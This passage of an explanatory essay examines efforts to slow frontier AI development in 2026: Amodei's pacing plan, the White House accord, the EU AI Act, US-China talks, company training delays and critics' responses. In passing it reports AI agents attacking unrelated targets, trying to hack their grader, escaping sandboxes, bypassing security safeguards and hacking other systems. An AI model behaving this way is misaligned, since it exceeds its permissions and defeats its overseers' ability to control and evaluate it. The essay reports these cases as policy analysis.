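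Maas's collection of candidate cases is broader still and includes delays that lasted decades or even centuries. Writing on Verfassungsblog in 2022, he acknowledged the argument that a cautious developer would leave the field to less scrupulous ones, but answered that history may justify more optimism.

Maas also includes technologies that people built and then abandoned, which may be weak evidence of restraint. An army that drops a weapon because it has a better one isn't holding back. A useful count would include only cases where somebody wanted the technology, could have built it and had a rival who might build it. Nuclear weapons clearly meet that test, but human cloning hardly does.

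### How AI differs

The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is commercial value. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but the AI model that worries a government may be the same one that its companies use to write software. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect arms control to fail for AI in general. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, because no economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. That distinction has become less clear since they wrote in December 2024, because AI companies now use the kinds of agents they sell to help build the next generation. A limit on work towards superintelligence could therefore also limit a popular product.

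AI is also much easier to copy. After South Africa dismantled its bombs, inspectors could visit and compare the remaining uranium with the factory's records. Nobody can check a deleted file that way, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company that had built a dangerous model could not prove every copy was gone. Gene-editing tools are cheap and widely available too, but each use produces only one child, while a stolen model could run on thousands of computers at once.

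AI is harder to monitor than missiles but easier to monitor than biological weapons such as anthrax. A large data centre is easy to see from space, but the work inside it isn't, and a better training method fits in a document. Companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to train one model across many separate sites. If those methods become good enough, developers won't need the large data centres that make AI easier to monitor.

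Diplomats may also have much less time than they had for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature five years after Kennedy's warning and came into force two years later. The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads grew sharply in six months. *The Closing Window* argues that automating this research could remove governments' ability to restrict it. Governments might still be able to stop it later, but doing so would be much harder economically and politically. Nobody knows how many chips can spread before governments lose the ability to restrict the research, so a government that waits for proof that the limit is near may act too late.

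## Whether attempts to slow AI have worked

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and imposed by governments if the labs didn't agree to it quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

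No leading company announced a pause, and no government ordered one. In May, Google said it was already training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. In July, Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so OpenAI may have done roughly what the letter asked for part of those six months. But he criticised the letter and didn't claim to be complying with it, and outsiders can't tell a deliberate pause from an ordinary gap between large training runs.

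The letter may have had slower effects. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and launched the institute now called AISI. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed politicians too, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed.

### Amodei's plan of September 2026

Three and a half years later, Amodei (2026), the head of a frontier AI company, made a similar request in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research, but people could also have used the time to write laws and set up inspections, which takes years and doesn't require a dangerous model.

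Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the system grading them, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They did little damage, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

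His remedy is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
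3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei left the promise itself to the second step, which depended on other companies and on governments. So in September, the plan required Anthropic to give up some privacy but did not slow its work.

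White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other company heads quickly backed the plan, including Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Hassabis called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed another look. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators but wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster and didn't want "a handful of entities" to control it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Nvidia might sell fewer chips in a slowdown, though that doesn't make Huang wrong.

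Altman had his own reasons to be interested in a pause. The day before Amodei's essay, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that, at a staff meeting, Altman had discussed pausing voluntarily along with rival labs. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, and that shortage may have made it easier to put off training a new model.

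### Five principles and a speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
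- Evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access, as some bank supervisors do.
- A speed limit would restrict the use of new models in building their successors.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth and newest principle concerns recursive self-improvement, which Amodei treats as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code for filtering data, which companies have let it do for years. At the other is "full" recursive self-improvement, with no people involved. To draw a line between them, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.

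Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself. It can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

The effect on speed depends on how much better the new model is at research, because staff can keep using the old one while they wait. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 14-day wait would delay the work by just over two days, because the company could have done the same work in 11.7 days with the new model. A 90-day wait would delay it by 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delays would be 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when progress is making large jumps, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it.

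A waiting period also gives evaluators time to work. A 90-day wait would be long enough for something like METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, but 14 days would allow only a much quicker check or one started during training.

Amodei still calls a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This implies that Anthropic could stop by itself, so "infeasible" must refer to stopping everyone. An industry-wide slowdown faces much the same obstacles, because companies would still have to trust that their rivals were complying, but it is easier to agree on, mainly because each company gives up less.

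OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. Written by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, it calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and says that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the proposed limits as evolving, so they could rise over time. How much they would slow OpenAI depends on who sets them and how close they are to what its models can already do.

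### What governments did

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks for:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and to stop them from hacking other systems.
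- An internal team to check that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord also creates no new legal requirements, although it allows that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

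Trump didn't follow it with stronger rules. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it against companies that make general-purpose models. Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can test models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

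Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI formally, perhaps before the end of the month, after their agents broke out of tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research. California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. A company can obey both laws and still develop AI as fast as it likes, unless a regulator finds a particular model too risky to sell.

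After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and China promised it "in November" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had specified which incidents would be serious enough to report.

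On 10 November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue, and the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, and said the governments had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place.

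An incident channel can make later agreements easier, even though it doesn't slow AI development itself. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, which limited no weapons, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

### What changed inside the companies

The clearest change is that outsiders now work inside two of the leading companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

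Giving outside evaluators access has already had an effect. Because of METR, readers of Anthropic's August risk report did not have to rely only on the company's account of how much its research was speeding up. But evaluators have no power to stop a training run.

Anthropic's cooperation with outside testers has also been uneven. White reports that the company decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing. AISI did test an early version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

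Companies have also held models back, but they have launched others in between.

| 2026 | Held back | Launched |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's frontier training | |
| By 11 September | | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| October and November | | Four of Google's Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, and general release of its new frontier models | |

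OpenAI was the first to slow down. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Lotz dates a delay to September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet. Both may be describing the same delay, and its length is unclear.

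OpenAI then delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay didn't keep the company from launching a later version within about two months. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

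Anthropic has announced that it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect models already on sale. Parekh adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse, and that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments and not permanent commitments.

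Moving staff to safety work may slow Anthropic more than delaying its next model's release does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that build its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. While they work on safety, they aren't making the next model more capable, although AI agents may take over some of their previous work.

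The launches since September don't show that these measures failed. A model released in November may have finished its main training months earlier, so a pause in training affects releases only later. Outsiders should be able to see Anthropic's delay in the release date of its next major model, if they can find out when the company would otherwise have finished it.

No one has published a measurement of a slowdown so far. METR's study ended before Anthropic announced the delay. If METR repeated the study and found Anthropic improving its models more slowly, that would be good evidence that pacing works. Delaying training is real restraint, but a company could make up some of the lost time by using more chips or better methods once it starts.

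### Critics who want more, and critics who want less

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks companies should stop building such systems, even if their rivals don't. He compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's September plan was like slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the slower speed from 50 to 85 after reading the November essay.

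He calculated that the 14-day wait would gain at most 84 days, assuming Anthropic needed six more generations of models to reach one it couldn't control and made no progress during each wait. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants required by law would gain 360 to 540 days on the same assumptions, close to the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September. But companies would keep working with their older models during the wait, so the real gain would be smaller in both cases. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same.

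In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the strategy behind the plan, a strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top". Under this strategy, Anthropic builds leading models carefully, and Amodei expects competitors to copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes competitors to build superintelligence sooner, and thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low.

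Embedded evaluators are fairly good evidence for Amodei's side. Anthropic committed to them in September, Altman promised the same within days, and OpenAI had signed agreements by mid-November. Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up. He argues that the strategy is justified overall because Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to make safer choices.

Others doubt that the companies mean it. On 19 November, the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at the protest. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Basu recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before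 the company's models began hacking other systems.

The timing gives these critics some support. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after selling shares to the public and three weeks after launching new models, when it had the least to lose from waiting. In September, Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would not require companies to give up commercial advantage. Rules that applied to every frontier company could protect the leaders from competitors.

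Investors didn't seem to think the delay would hurt the company. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially since rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend. But if caution raises a company's value, competitors may copy it for selfish reasons, which would suit Amodei's strategy.

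Amodei defends the six-week delay by arguing that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose a large part of any lead by waiting that long. This also weakens the charge of self-interest somewhat, because no other company had to wait.

Other critics fear that slowing down will give rivals, above all China, the lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China's foreign ministry called the American warnings "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down.

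Amodei, who shares part of this fear, thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, four six-week delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead. He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, which would use up even a twelve-month lead. So American restraint alone can't provide that much time unless the United States is willing to fall behind.

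Amodei proposes slowing China as well, through tighter controls on chip exports, while seeking an agreement on safety. The first aim makes the second harder, since a government has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. But China's leaders have their own worries about AI. White reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks and biased information.
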